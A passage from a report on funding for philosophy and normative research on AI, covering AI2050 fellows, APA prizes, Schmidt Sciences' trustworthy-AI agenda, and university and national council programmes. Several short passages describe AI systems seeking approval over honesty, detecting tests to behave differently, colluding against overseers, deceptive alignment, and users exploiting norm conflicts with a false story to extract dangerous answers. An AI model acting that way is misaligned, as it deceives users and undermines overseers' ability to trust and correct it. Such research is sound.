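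Tobias Rees, a senior fellow in 2023, is a borderline case. He has held chairs in the humanities, writes about the history of concepts such as "the human", and runs Limn, which AI2050's *Tobias Rees* describes as a studio at the intersection of philosophy, art and technology. Schmidt Futures included philosophy among the fields of that year's senior fellows, presumably because of him. Counting him as a philosopher would raise the figure for 2023 to three.

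Philosophers made up a fifth of AI2050's first cohort and less than 4% of the 107 fellows since. One or two nominations could noticeably change the share in any year, but the fall is large. One possible reason is that interest in engineering rose sharply after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The programme may also have begun with the best-known philosophers in the field and then found fewer obvious candidates. AI2050 does not publish its nominations, so outsiders cannot tell whether nominators suggested fewer philosophers or the programme became less likely to choose them.

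The programme also supports people outside philosophy who work on normative questions about AI. Gillian Hadfield, a senior fellow in 2023, is a legal scholar and economist who studies how AI systems could follow human norms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist in the first cohort, argues that machines should stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. The programme has also supported people from AI safety organisations, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

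Still, most recent projects are technical. The European research network ELLIS reports that, in the 2026 cohort, Francis Bach will build an external auditing system that assesses when the evidence supports an AI system's action and when the system should defer, and Bernhard Schölkopf will work on AI systems that learn about causes by acting and experimenting. Moore and Halpern report that the economist Sendhil Mullainathan will try to turn patterns that AI detects into theories that scientists can test.

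### What the philosophers study

AI2050 labels each fellow's profile with a hard problem. The seven philosophers in the first four cohorts have five different labels between them, so the programme does not confine philosophy to the question of what it means to be human.

Kasirzadeh, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and part-time at Google DeepMind, has the project closest to value alignment as engineers understand it. According to AI2050's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, she combines philosophy with game theory and systems theory and applies the results to language models, while most approaches rely mainly on technical analysis.

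Eggert, at Stanford, studies the ethics of handing decisions to AI. If a program decided asylum claims with fewer mistakes than officials make, a woman it turned away might still complain that no human being had considered her case. Someone who cares only about results would see little in the complaint, since a human official would have been more likely to get her case wrong. Her project, described in AI2050's *Linda Eggert*, covers whether people have a right to a human decision in some areas of life, and what else of moral importance might be lost without human decision-makers. It extends to military uses of AI. In 2025 Eggert also won a prize from the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for US philosophers, for an essay on autonomous weapons and the laws of war.

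Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher of law, thinks existing human rights frameworks need additions because they predate AI. AI2050's *John Tasioulas* describes his plans to propose new human rights, write guidelines that help developers build them into AI systems, and find ways for AI to improve democratic deliberation, which could help defend those rights. A sceptic might reply that governments could achieve more by applying old rights, such as privacy and a fair trial, to AI. Zerilli, a former lawyer with a doctorate in cognitive science and philosophy, works on institutions. AI2050's *Community Perspective* connects his research with problem 9.

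Fazelpour's project at Northeastern University is about teams of people and machines. For example, a hospital might ask a radiologist to check a model's reading of every scan. Together they may find more tumours than either would alone, but if the radiologist gets into the habit of agreeing, the hospital loses the second opinion. AI2050's *Sina Fazelpour* describes a framework for designing such teams to use the strengths of both people and machines, with practical and ethical values in mind.

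Two of the projects are mainly about knowledge rather than what people ought to do. Karina Vold, at the University of Toronto, studies how people can learn from discoveries that AI helps make in science, medicine or mathematics. A researcher may get a correct result from AI without understanding why it is correct. AI2050's page *Karina Vold* lists this project under Alignment, which suggests that the labels are rather loose.

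Millière, at Oxford, studies what he calls interpretability illusions. Researchers who look inside a language model sometimes find a component that seems to represent a particular idea, and switching it off changes the model's answers as they expected. They may still be wrong about what the component does, because it might do several jobs, or switching it off might have changed the answers through a different mechanism. AI2050's *Raphaël Millière* explains that he wants to develop concepts and methods for avoiding such mistakes and apply them to how models reason with variables, such as working out y when a program sets x to 3 and then y to x.

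Danks, of the University of Virginia, has $1 million over three years, nearly the same amount that the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Seth Lazar's team for its project on agents. He observes that earlier technologies changed what people valued, and expects AI to do the same. AI systems also learn from their users, so human values and those of AI may keep changing each other. For example, an assistant might learn that a user prefers short answers and make them even shorter, until she loses patience for long arguments. The assistant would then suit her better than ever by her current standards, but only because it had helped change them. This complicates AI2050's own question, because people in 2050 could sincerely call AI beneficial after it had changed what they meant by "beneficial". Danks intends to produce both a theory of how these changes happen and practical guidance for designing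 and governing AI.

### The American Philosophical Association's AI2050 Prizes

Schmidt Sciences also pays for two $10,000 prizes, which the American Philosophical Association awards to one early-career and one established researcher. AI2050 announced the first round with a deadline in June 2024. Unlike the fellowships, the prizes are open to submissions, which can address any of the ten hard problems and can be interdisciplinary as long as they engage with philosophical issues.

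The APA gave Millière the 2025 early-career prize for "Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment", so he has received AI2050 money twice. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, Millière argues that current training can reinforce superficial responses, and that people with bad intentions can exploit conflicts between these three norms.

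For example, somebody might ask how a certain poison works and add that a child has just swallowed it. Being helpful favors answering, but avoiding harm seems to favor both answering and refusing, since the answer could save the child or help kill someone else. A model that has only learned which requests to refuse may give in to a convincing story, because it has no reliable way of weighing one norm against another. A company could put a separate filter in front of the model, but the filter would also have to distinguish the worried parent from the poisoner. A model that thinks carefully could still be deceived, as people are by confidence tricks. The prize committee praised the paper for showing detailed knowledge of how developers train language models and for its treatment of the ethical questions.

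Mathias Risse of Harvard won the prize for established researchers with "Moral Status and Political Membership: Toward a Political Theory for Life 3.0", from his 2023 book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*. "Life 3.0" is the physicist Max Tegmark's name for life that can redesign both its body and its mind, as an advanced AI might. Risse examines the moral status of such beings and their place in a political community. Manyika's list of hard problems doesn't mention this topic, so the prize committee evidently interprets the list broadly.

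### The Humanities and AI Virtual Institute

Schmidt Sciences' Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) spends most of its money on work outside philosophy. In 2025 it gave about $11 million to 23 teams. Its second call, *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2025), offered between $100,000 and $800,000 for projects of one to three years, with 15 to 25 awards expected. Universities and nonprofits anywhere could apply until the deadline in March 2026.

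Schmidt Sciences wants the institute to help humanities scholars use AI to answer questions in their own fields, and to use knowledge from the humanities to improve AI, which still has trouble with many languages and with historical and cultural differences. Ideally, each project has one leader from the humanities and one from AI, and addresses research questions from both sides. The call describes the field as "digital humanities". A philosopher and a computer scientist tracing the idea of conscience through ten thousand old sermons would fit this description well, but a philosopher arguing about when an AI system should refuse an order would be much harder to fit.

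Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026) lists smaller grants to eleven teams that are trying out ideas for larger projects. Eight of the teams mainly use AI to study or record something other than AI. Their aims include dating Akkadian literature, reading colonial archives from Paraguay, matching the names of enslaved people to census records, capturing dancers' movements, reconstructing how Romans played a board game and communicating with plants. Two others study fiction written by AI, including why it so rarely immerses the reader.

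Only one team focuses mainly on the values in AI systems. It is using James Baldwin's writings to investigate how language models represent, distort or erase moral, aesthetic and social values. Much of that is a factual question, but deciding what counts as a distortion is partly a normative judgement. None of the eleven descriptions mentions philosophy.

### The Science of Trustworthy AI

Schmidt Sciences' most generous programme has a different purpose, which is to help people understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences had already awarded $10 million for AI safety research in February 2025, according to AI2050. For 2026 it published a detailed agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, and a request for proposals.

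The agenda defines technical alignment as making sure that a system's behaviour matches the intended specification. On this definition, somebody has already decided what the specification should be. Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical half and a normative half, and the definition leaves out much, but not all, of the normative half.

The first aim is to find out why systems that behave well in training go wrong elsewhere. A company might train an assistant on customer ratings to make it helpful, but end up teaching it to seek approval. The difference would appear only when customers disliked the honest answer. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to explain how training produces such unintended goals and to find signs that predict these failures before release.

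The second aim is to develop better tests and remedies. A test of honesty is of little use if a model can detect it and behave differently the rest of the time, so researchers have to show that a test measures the intended property and predicts behaviour in real use. The remedies should change what a system learns, not just its output. According to the agenda, current methods often work through "surface-level shaping" that fails in new situations. Millière's prize-winning paper makes a similar criticism.

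The third aim concerns systems that outperform the people who supervise them. A supervisor who cannot check a long piece of work might watch two models argue about it, or break it into parts small enough to check. Schmidt Sciences wants experiments on when such methods succeed and when they fail. It also wants work on groups of AI agents, which could collude against their overseers or cause harm together even if each seems safe alone.

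Two of the more than thirty groups of questions directly raise normative issues, both under the second aim. One is about the written principles that developers give their models. Schmidt Sciences asks how far better principles can reduce misalignment, and how models can "represent value uncertainty appropriately and act robustly under normative ambiguity".

The word "appropriately" raises a philosophical problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete all the email of a relative who has died. The agent might put a 70% probability on the view that the relative's wishes no longer matter and 30% on the view that they do. If it acts on the more likely view, it deletes everything. If it also weighs how bad a mistake would be, it may stop and ask, because answering takes the user a minute and the deletion is permanent. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and some doubt that the stakes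 can be compared across different moral views. Engineers can test whether a model follows either rule, but they can't use those tests to decide which rule it should follow.

The other group of questions is about human agency. Schmidt Sciences asks whether some interventions preserve people's agency instead of replacing it, and suggests measuring how much better a person does with an AI system's help. This would be easy to measure but could miss a decline in the person's own ability. For example, a driver with a navigation system arrives sooner but gradually forgets how to find the way. The Templeton World Charity Foundation worried about this kind of loss in its call on morality.

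The agenda has more work for philosophers of mind and science than for moral philosophers. Schmidt Sciences wants to define misalignment precisely enough to measure it, and to know when a model has anything like beliefs and when "goal" is a useful word for what drives its behaviour. The agenda defines a goal as whatever a system reliably steers toward in different contexts. This resembles the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Yet the agenda's introduction mentions machine learning, control theory, economics and law as fields with similar problems, but not philosophy.

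The terms of the call also favour technical teams. Schmidt Sciences offered one to three years of funding in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million, and it was most interested in the larger proposals. It also offered computing power and help from software engineers. Reviewers were to judge whether a project would reduce risks from advanced AI and whether the team had the technical expertise for it. Schmidt Sciences lists vague methods, such as "we will explore" in place of concrete experiments and analyses, among the common reasons for rejection, and philosophers often describe their plans that way. A philosopher's best chance would be to join a group of engineers, since Schmidt Sciences gave preference to collaborations between labs.

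### What the different award sizes mean for philosophers

AI2050 has awarded philosophers roughly $3.8 million in fellowships over five years, or 3% of the Schmidts' commitment. This estimate, based on published figures, assumes that the eight philosophers received about $1 million each if they were senior fellows and about $300,000 each if they were early-career fellows. A single award in the upper tier of the trustworthy AI programme could exceed that total.

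The gap partly reflects costs. Experiments on large models need computers and engineers, while Eggert can study the right to a human decision without either. A tenfold difference in funding therefore doesn't show that Schmidt Sciences considers one question ten times as important as another. Smaller awards also suit some projects better, and AI2050 can fund workshops as well as individuals, as it did with its field-building grant to Lazar's lab.

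But the costs don't explain why only some researchers can apply for large grants. Manyika's list of ten problems includes the meaning of human life alongside the control of powerful AI. A team that studies control can apply for $5 million with a proposal based on a detailed agenda. A philosopher who studies meaning has no comparable call for proposals. She can submit finished work for a $10,000 prize, or find a partner in computer science and apply to the humanities institute, but she needs a nomination for a fellowship.

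## What do universities and national research councils fund?

Universities already employ both philosophers and computer scientists, so they can pay them to work together without first persuading an outside funder. Some do this through "grand challenge" schemes, internal competitions that give a large team several years of funding for one broad problem. National research councils have much bigger budgets, but they mostly expect researchers to apply from within a discipline. Universities and councils both depend heavily on public money and have to explain what the public gets for it.

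### Humanising Machine Intelligence in Canberra

The Australian National University (ANU) started its Grand Challenges scheme in 2017 with AU$50 million, according to LabOnline's *Award-winning wearable sensor technologies could transform personalised medicine* (2017). ANU wanted the scheme to address problems too large for any single discipline, and the first winner was a plan to detect disease early with wearable sensors.

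The competition included a night of pitches on stage in September 2018. Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), written by a blogger who attended, reports that four teams were presenting and one would get the money. Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), which the university went on to fund, spoke first. A contest like this rewards a team that can explain its problem to people outside the field, whereas peer reviewers are usually specialists who look for weaknesses in the method.

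HMI began in 2019 under Seth Lazar. ANU promised it more than AU$1.5 million a year for at least three years. The total of at least AU$4.5 million was several times what the Templeton World Charity Foundation later gave Lazar's team to study language-model agents. By 2020 HMI had ten lead researchers from philosophy, law, sociology, political science and computer science, along with nine fellows and three PhD students.

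The university announced that the team would design "Australian values" into AI. Lazar said at the launch that the team was not assuming that it knew what those values were or that there was only one set. He said that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny, so "the values we build in should be democratically legitimate".

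That answer has a problem, because a majority can choose badly. According to HMI's call for PhD students, which ANU published in 2020, people use power justly if they do the right things with it, and legitimately if they also respond appropriately to the will of the governed. Suppose a welfare agency uses an algorithm to catch fraud. If the algorithm stops only the right payments, but no law authorises it and nobody outside the agency knows how it works, the results may be just even though the agency's power is not legitimate. If voters knowingly back an algorithm that cuts off honest claimants, the decision has democratic support but the results are unjust. A team that promises to build in democratically legitimate values has to decide what to do in the second case.

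The team divided its work into four themes. The first was governments' use of AI. The second was personalisation, including whether targeted advertising is objectionable and how platforms should distribute attention fairly. The third, algorithmic ethics, contained the most abstract questions. For example, AI planners choose whole sequences of actions, but the team wrote that moral philosophy had no corresponding theory of how to act well over time and under risk. A delivery robot might have a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring somebody each time it crosses a road. One crossing seems acceptable, but over 10,000 crossings the chance of at least one injury is almost 10%. It is unclear whether the designer should judge the single crossing or the whole series. The team also asked whether designers should aim at moral truth or give weight to disagreement.

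The fourth theme was how people change when they work with machines, including whether they lose moral skill. The Templeton World Charity Foundation began funding Lazar's work on the same question a year later.

By April 2023, the computer scientist Lexing Xie was directing HMI, according to UT Austin (2023). That year HMI and ANU's School of Computing offered small grants, described in ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant* (2023). Teams of one to four academics could apply for between AU$5,000 and AU$25,000, from a total of up to AU$200,000. At least one member had to belong to the School of Computing, so a philosopher could apply only with a partner from the School. The panel judged the contribution to "computing in society", the team, the likely impact and the capacity a project would build. A project could do well on all four without addressing a normative question. The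 organisers hoped the scheme would bring the university outside research income within three to five years.

In November 2023 more than 150 people attended a finale at which ANU celebrated the legacy of the five grand challenges, though Kate Reynolds, who spoke for the project on social cohesion, said that research across disciplines is hard even if it sounds simple on paper. HMI's seed projects were due to run through 2024. Xie now directs the university's Integrated AI Network, which connects researchers across campus. ANU lists twelve topics for the network, including ethics and normative theory, climate change, robotics and biomedicine.

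An equally generous successor looks unlikely soon, because ANU has had significant deficits since 2020 (*DVCRI Organisational Change Proposal*, 2025). Budget uncertainty also led the University of Nebraska-Lincoln to cancel the last round of its Grand Challenges initiative (Washburn, *Grand Challenges initiative concludes*, 2025).

### Good Systems in Texas

Good Systems, one of three grand challenges at the University of Texas at Austin, studies how to design AI that benefits society. The university was to give each challenge $10 million over eight to ten years. It chose the three by merging its researchers' ideas rather than holding a contest. It asked for ideas in 2016, sorted them into themes and held "MANY meetings" (UT Austin, 2021) before teams submitted plans.

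In 2020 Good Systems invited proposals under three headings: define, evaluate and build. The first had a philosophical question, "What does it mean for a system that uses AI technology to be good?" The grants lasted up to a year and came in three sizes, capped at $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. Teams applying for the largest had to include a partner from the City of Austin. According to Good Systems' *Year 2 Project Grant Opportunities Announced*, reviewers strongly favoured teams that combined the humanities, the social sciences and technical fields. Applicants also had to name the outside funders they would approach next and explain how the project would improve their chances of getting that funding.

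This condition seems to have worked. Good Systems' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* lists 147 active researchers and $21 million in external funding, about twice what the university promised. The Daily Texan's *$1 million investment allows for ethical AI research at UT* reported that $1 million came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. But when a university treats its own grants as seed money, other funders choose many of the later topics.

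By 2025 Good Systems had also answered its question from 2020, defining a good system as a partnership between people and AI that strengthens human agency, fosters trust and transparency, and supports an open society. Most of its core projects now apply values like these to particular technologies, including public cameras, fact-checking tools and robots.

In one project, researchers used interviews, focus groups and workshops to ask the City of Austin's skilled tradespeople about "smart" hand tools. They found that mentoring, looking after tools and communicating clearly were essential to safety, and developed tools with safety alerts and training simulations that support these habits. The project is good evidence of what the workers value, but it doesn't settle whether the city should keep a job that a machine could do more cheaply, because the team started from the view that AI should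 add to human skill rather than replace it.

The latest grants are even more practical. *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants to Six Faculty Teams Advancing Human-Centered AI* (Wolman, 2026) lists projects on access to maternity care, flood protection for tribal nations, self-driving cars for blind passengers, barriers for disabled people on campus, lung disease, and image generators for schoolchildren. The investigators come from departments including astronomy, rhetoric and mechanical engineering, but none is listed as a philosopher. In September 2026, the university also launched a $30 million effort to study how people and robots adapt to each other (UT Austin, 2026).

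### How research councils choose

A research council usually publishes an open call, has experts in the relevant field review each proposal, and funds the best-ranked ones for a fixed term. Applicants don't need to be nominated, as they do for an AI2050 fellowship, or to choose a topic that fits a founder's charter. A philosopher can propose a question that interests only other philosophers, who will judge its merit.

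The Australian Research Council (ARC) funded more than 29,000 of the over 126,000 applications it received between 2004 and 2024, or about 23%, according to its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026). The average project received AU$720,000 in 2024. Three-quarters of the grants awarded in 2023 were for three years, and only 5% were for five years or longer.

Odds like these disadvantage work that combines philosophy with computer science. For example, a proposal might test whether language models can tell a legitimate order from an illegitimate one. A philosopher might admire its account of legitimacy but find the experiments shallow, while a computer scientist might like the experiments but see no need for a long discussion of legitimacy. If each reviewer marks down the half that interests them less, the proposal can lose to one that is merely solid within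 a single field. Applicants can respond by adding experts from both fields, but that costs money and complicates the plan.

Researchers told the ARC during its review that its assessment might be too conservative for highly novel or risky projects. The council thinks low success rates may have narrowed universities' ideas of which projects can win funding. These are opinions from a consultation, but they come from people who write and assess the applications.

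Another difficulty is that AI can change a great deal during a grant's fixed term. The Australian Research Council's *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018) records AU$380,000 for a project that was approved in November 2018 and ended, after an extension, in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. The question of what counts as a good explanation remains relevant after such a change, but experiments on particular systems may not. Philosophers who work on concepts are therefore less affected by slow funding than those who test models.

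Councils also ask how research will benefit the country. About 80% of the research that the ARC funds supports an official national priority, and the council is reconsidering the "national interest test" that applicants face. Researchers have adapted their applications to these expectations. The description of ANU's *Finding equivalence between natural and artificial intelligences*, a project in philosophy and neuroscience, starts with healthcare, transport, manufacturing and education in Australia. It then turns to the philosophical task of finding principles for comparing the two kinds of intelligence. Stating a national benefit may change only the first paragraph of an application, but it is harder to do for a question like whether an AI system can be wronged, where any benefit to Australian industry would be far-fetched.

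Peer reviewers do not always make the final decision on grants. Stuart Robert, then Australia's acting education minister, vetoed six Australian Research Council (ARC) grants, and Brian Schmidt called for an overhaul of the system (The Canberra Times' *Political interference an existential threat to unis*). The ARC has had an independent board since July 2024, but ministers will still approve the grants in its planned scheme for national priorities, and these will be among the largest it offers.

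From 2027 the Australian Research Council will gradually replace its fifteen schemes with seven and stop paying the salaries of mid-career and senior fellows. It expects the savings to help fund up to 200 more projects a year. Losing salary funding will affect philosophers more than most researchers, because they usually need grants to pay for their time. Project grants will still cover teaching relief, and researchers within five years of their PhD will be able to apply for about 300 three-year fellowships in each round. A new scheme called Explore will fund riskier research, but it will get only about 5% of the budget.

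### Where Australia's council files philosophy of AI

The ARC has funded philosophy of AI through its ordinary competitions. Besides Lazar's grants, for example, it gave an early-career award to Raphaël Millière, then at Macquarie University, whose AI2050 fellowship covers similar ground. CivicGraph's *Philosophical Foundations of Mechanistic Understanding in AI* (2026) lists the award under philosophy. Millière set out to connect the low-level mechanisms of AI systems with their observable behaviour, develop new interpretability methods and apply the results to "critical safety issues". The project on explanation has "human-centred approach" in its title, but the council classified it under science and engineering. A topic on the border between philosophy and those fields can evidently be classified either way, and the choice affects who reads the proposal.

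The government has also asked for work on AI directly. In 2018 the ARC paid AU$230,280.60 for a one-year study of the opportunities, risks and consequences of wide use of AI in Australia, under a scheme for research on priorities set by the Commonwealth Science Council (Australian Research Council's *Deployment of artificial intelligence and what it presents for Australia* (2018)). The ARC's longest commitment in this area is the seven-year Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which works on responsible, ethical and inclusive automated decisions. The centre secured AU$14.4 million in new investment, according to ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025).

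### Applied ethics in Britain, new concepts in the Netherlands

Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) set up a programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) to give the humanities a bigger role in work on responsible AI. Ewa Luger and the philosopher Shannon Vallor lead it from the University of Edinburgh, with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, as partners. BRAID has £15.9 million in funding, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*, and runs from October 2022 to May 2029.

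The programme has funded ten six-month studies, worth £2.2 million in total, on responsible AI in areas such as policing and education, and 25 fellowships with partners including Microsoft and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* describes the programme's aim as public discussion of a "humane vision for AI, not just harm reduction". This aim is closer to those of the Templeton foundations than to those of a safety funder.

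BRAID's largest grants went to three "demonstrators", three-year projects that test ways of making AI more responsible in real settings. UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* set the maximum full cost of a project at £1.1 million, of which the AHRC would pay 80%. Each project needed at least two partners outside universities, and at least 51% of it had to fall within the AHRC's subjects. Teams from a single discipline could not apply, and the AHRC ruled out projects "focused on theoretical research" without significant applied work. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* reports that the three winning projects deal with live music, immersive art and sustainability.

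The 51% rule stops engineers from adding a token ethicist to a technical project. But under these rules, a philosopher who wants to know when anyone may hand authority to a machine would have to turn the question into a study of, say, one local council's housing service. The AHRC could reply that companies and governments already have plenty of general principles and don't know how to follow them. That is a fair point about principles most people accept, such as treating applicants equally. It is weaker where people disagree about the principle itself, because researchers have to adopt some view of what is responsible before they can test anything in a demonstrator.

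The Dutch government gave €17.9 million over ten years to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a programme led by the philosopher Philip Brey with researchers from seven institutions. The money came from Gravitation, the Dutch Research Council's largest competitive scheme according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*. No philosophy project had won Gravitation funding before (University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*).

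Brey's team thinks that new technology can disrupt the concepts people use to judge it, such as autonomy, justice and responsibility, so philosophers have to revise those concepts first. Doctors, for example, had to reconsider what they meant by death once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working. AI may similarly disrupt the concept of responsibility if a system causes harm that no designer, owner or user could have foreseen. People could then look harder for someone to blame, or accept that the old concept no longer fits. A sceptic would suspect that the old concept is fine and that saying otherwise mainly benefits the company that sold the system.

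The programme also covers synthetic biology and climate technology, so AI gets only part of the €17.9 million. It runs for ten years, long enough to pursue a theoretical question, change direction and train a cohort of PhD students. Other Dutch funding is more applied. In 2025, the council agreed to fund a five-year, €2.4 million laboratory on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI in technical industry, led by a professor of science and engineering (University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025)).

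### Cuts in the United States

The US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) began an initiative on AI in October 2023. In August 2024 it awarded $2.72 million to five new research centres (NEH, 2024). One of them, at North Carolina State University, received $500,000 to study the ethics of agent-based AI. A member of its team said there had not been "much support for that kind of research" before, according to *NEH awards college grants for research into cultural implications of AI*.

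In April 2025, the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants. The University of Oklahoma lost a $498,129 grant that included funding for an AI centre, OU Daily reported. The University of Richmond lost $491,863 for a centre that would have linked fifteen colleges and studied, among other things, how people want to design AI and what they don't want it to do. Its organisers had planned it for two years and were about to open it (Michigan Public, 2025).

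The NEH continued to fund work on AI. That summer it awarded Georgetown University $500,000 for an AI centre, with up to $250,000 more in matching funds (NEH, 2025). It also opened a new competition to fund about five centres with $2.5 million in total. NEH's *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the purpose as a clearer understanding of AI and "its implications for the United States". Humanities scholars were still to lead the centres and ask humanities questions. The cancellations therefore don't show that the administration objected to philosophy of AI as such.

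On May 7, 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and ordered the NEH to reinstate every grant. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, says that officials from the administration's cost-cutting team had used ChatGPT to override the scholarly reviewers (ACLS, *May 13, 2026 Advocacy Update*). Grantees must submit a form and answer questions about their budget and staff before they get their awards back (NEH, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*). *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026) reported that in July it was still unclear when the money would arrive. Nearly a third of that month's new grants went to projects on the country's 250th anniversary. The administration's proposed budget for 2027 would abolish the agency.

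The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the technical side of such research, has also been involved in litigation. In May 2026 a federal appeals court issued an order to it, the NEH and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the law firm Feldesman (2026). The foundation also supports a graduate training scheme in Austin. In 2023 the organisers called it a traineeship in "Ethical AI", and their website now has the heading "Safe and Responsible AI" (UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023)). They don't explain the change, but "safe" is easier to defend when a government is looking for grants with political content.

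### Canada funds social research as AI safety

Canada has gone further in using the word "safety". In March 2026, the research organisation CIFAR awarded over CA$1 million to eight projects on sociotechnical AI safety (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The money comes from the federal innovation department through the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The average is roughly CA$130,000 per project, less than a fifth of an average ARC grant.

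Four of the projects are about what AI does to people's beliefs and judgement:

- **Misinformation.** One team will test in English and French how well AI corrects false beliefs, and whether it should adapt its answers to a person's way of thinking.
- **Repeated conversations.** Another will compare voters who talk to the same chatbot several times with voters who talk to it once, to find out whether familiarity makes it more persuasive.
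- **Public consultations.** A third will try out safeguards that detect biased AI advice while citizens are still deliberating.
- **Artificial empathy.** The psychologist Michael Inzlicht will study when a caring tone leads people to trust medical advice too much.

Inzlicht's project uses the term "deceptive alignment" for artificial care that manipulates trust. Safety researchers usually use it for a model that behaves well in training so that training won't change its other goals. A chatbot can sound caring and mislead patients without any such plan. The two problems are less alike than the shared term suggests, though both involve people trusting a system because of how it appears.

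The remaining four concern rules and institutions. One combines the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace with the economist Elinor Ostrom's theory of how communities manage shared resources, to let Indigenous communities oversee AI. Another would certify AI systems for particular professional roles, as a state licenses doctors. A third is meant to improve language models' grasp of social norms and institutions.

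The last is the closest to value alignment. Its team wants communities to steer a model's behaviour by methods such as quadratic voting, which lets people show how much they care. Each voter gets a fixed number of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² of them. With 100 credits, somebody could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the one before, which limits how many votes people can put on a single issue, but a minority that cares deeply can still outvote an indifferent majority.

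Whether it should be able to is a normative question. The method gives a persecuted minority some protection, but it helps fanatics in the same way. It also doesn't settle who belongs to the community or whether some behaviour should be excluded from the vote altogether. Economists can work out how people would vote strategically under each rule, but choosing between the rules depends partly on what makes a collective decision fair. CIFAR says the projects look at safety through the social sciences and humanities, but the fields it names are computer science, sociology, economics and Indigenous governance, not philosophy.

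### Which normative questions public funders ask

Fairness is the most common theme. HMI studied wrongful discrimination and the distribution of attention, Good Systems has a project on racial equity, and BRAID wants an economy with AI that is "fair for all". Accountability is nearly as common, usually along with the demand that people subject to a decision be able to get an explanation. Legitimacy and democracy were central to HMI and are central to half of the Canadian projects. Work comes up less often, in the study of hand tools and the plan to certify AI for professional roles.

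One reason for this pattern is that many of these schemes favour projects with partners outside the university. A police force or a bank can join a study of fair decisions because people complain about its decisions. A project on whether AI systems have moral status has no obvious partner, and none of the university or council programmes described here makes that its main question. The choice between moral theories is nearly as rare a topic. HMI studied it with its university's own money, and the Dutch programme gives philosophers time for comparably basic work, but both had long-term funding and few conditions about immediate use.

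Public funders also tend to focus on their own countries. ANU advertised Australian values, the AHRC limited its demonstrators to research focused on the UK, and the NEH asked about implications for the United States. This makes sense for agencies that answer to taxpayers, but an AI system released in California affects people in countries that have no say in its design. Few of these programmes include much work on what people owe to foreigners or future generations, although HMI planned some work on the global South and the Indigenous project in Canada refers to stewardship over seven generations.

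Universities and research councils also rarely fund work on catastrophic risks, even when they label the research as AI safety. The eight Canadian projects deal with persuasion, trust, bias and oversight, and none of their descriptions mentions human extinction or loss of human control over AI.

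## How do funders worried about existential risk decide what to support?

Universities and research councils mostly leave catastrophic risks from AI to private donors. Safety funders spend far more on these risks than the Templeton foundations spend on AI. Research councils ask experts which proposals are the best in their field, while safety funders more often ask how much good the next dollar would do and trust a few people to estimate it.

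### The main safety funders and their budgets

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation dropped the name Open Philanthropy because it was working with more donors. It directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before.

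*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total includes $352 million committed in August alone, nearly three times what the John Templeton Foundation gave to all its subjects in 2023. Grantees will receive much of Coefficient Giving's money over several years, and some of it, like part of Resolution's $160 million, depends on conditions.

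Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026 by a newcomer to the field, says Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and estimates $350 million for 2026. That estimate comes from taking how much a total on Longview's website grew in the first half of 2026 and doubling it, so it could be well off.

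The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Nearly $10 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

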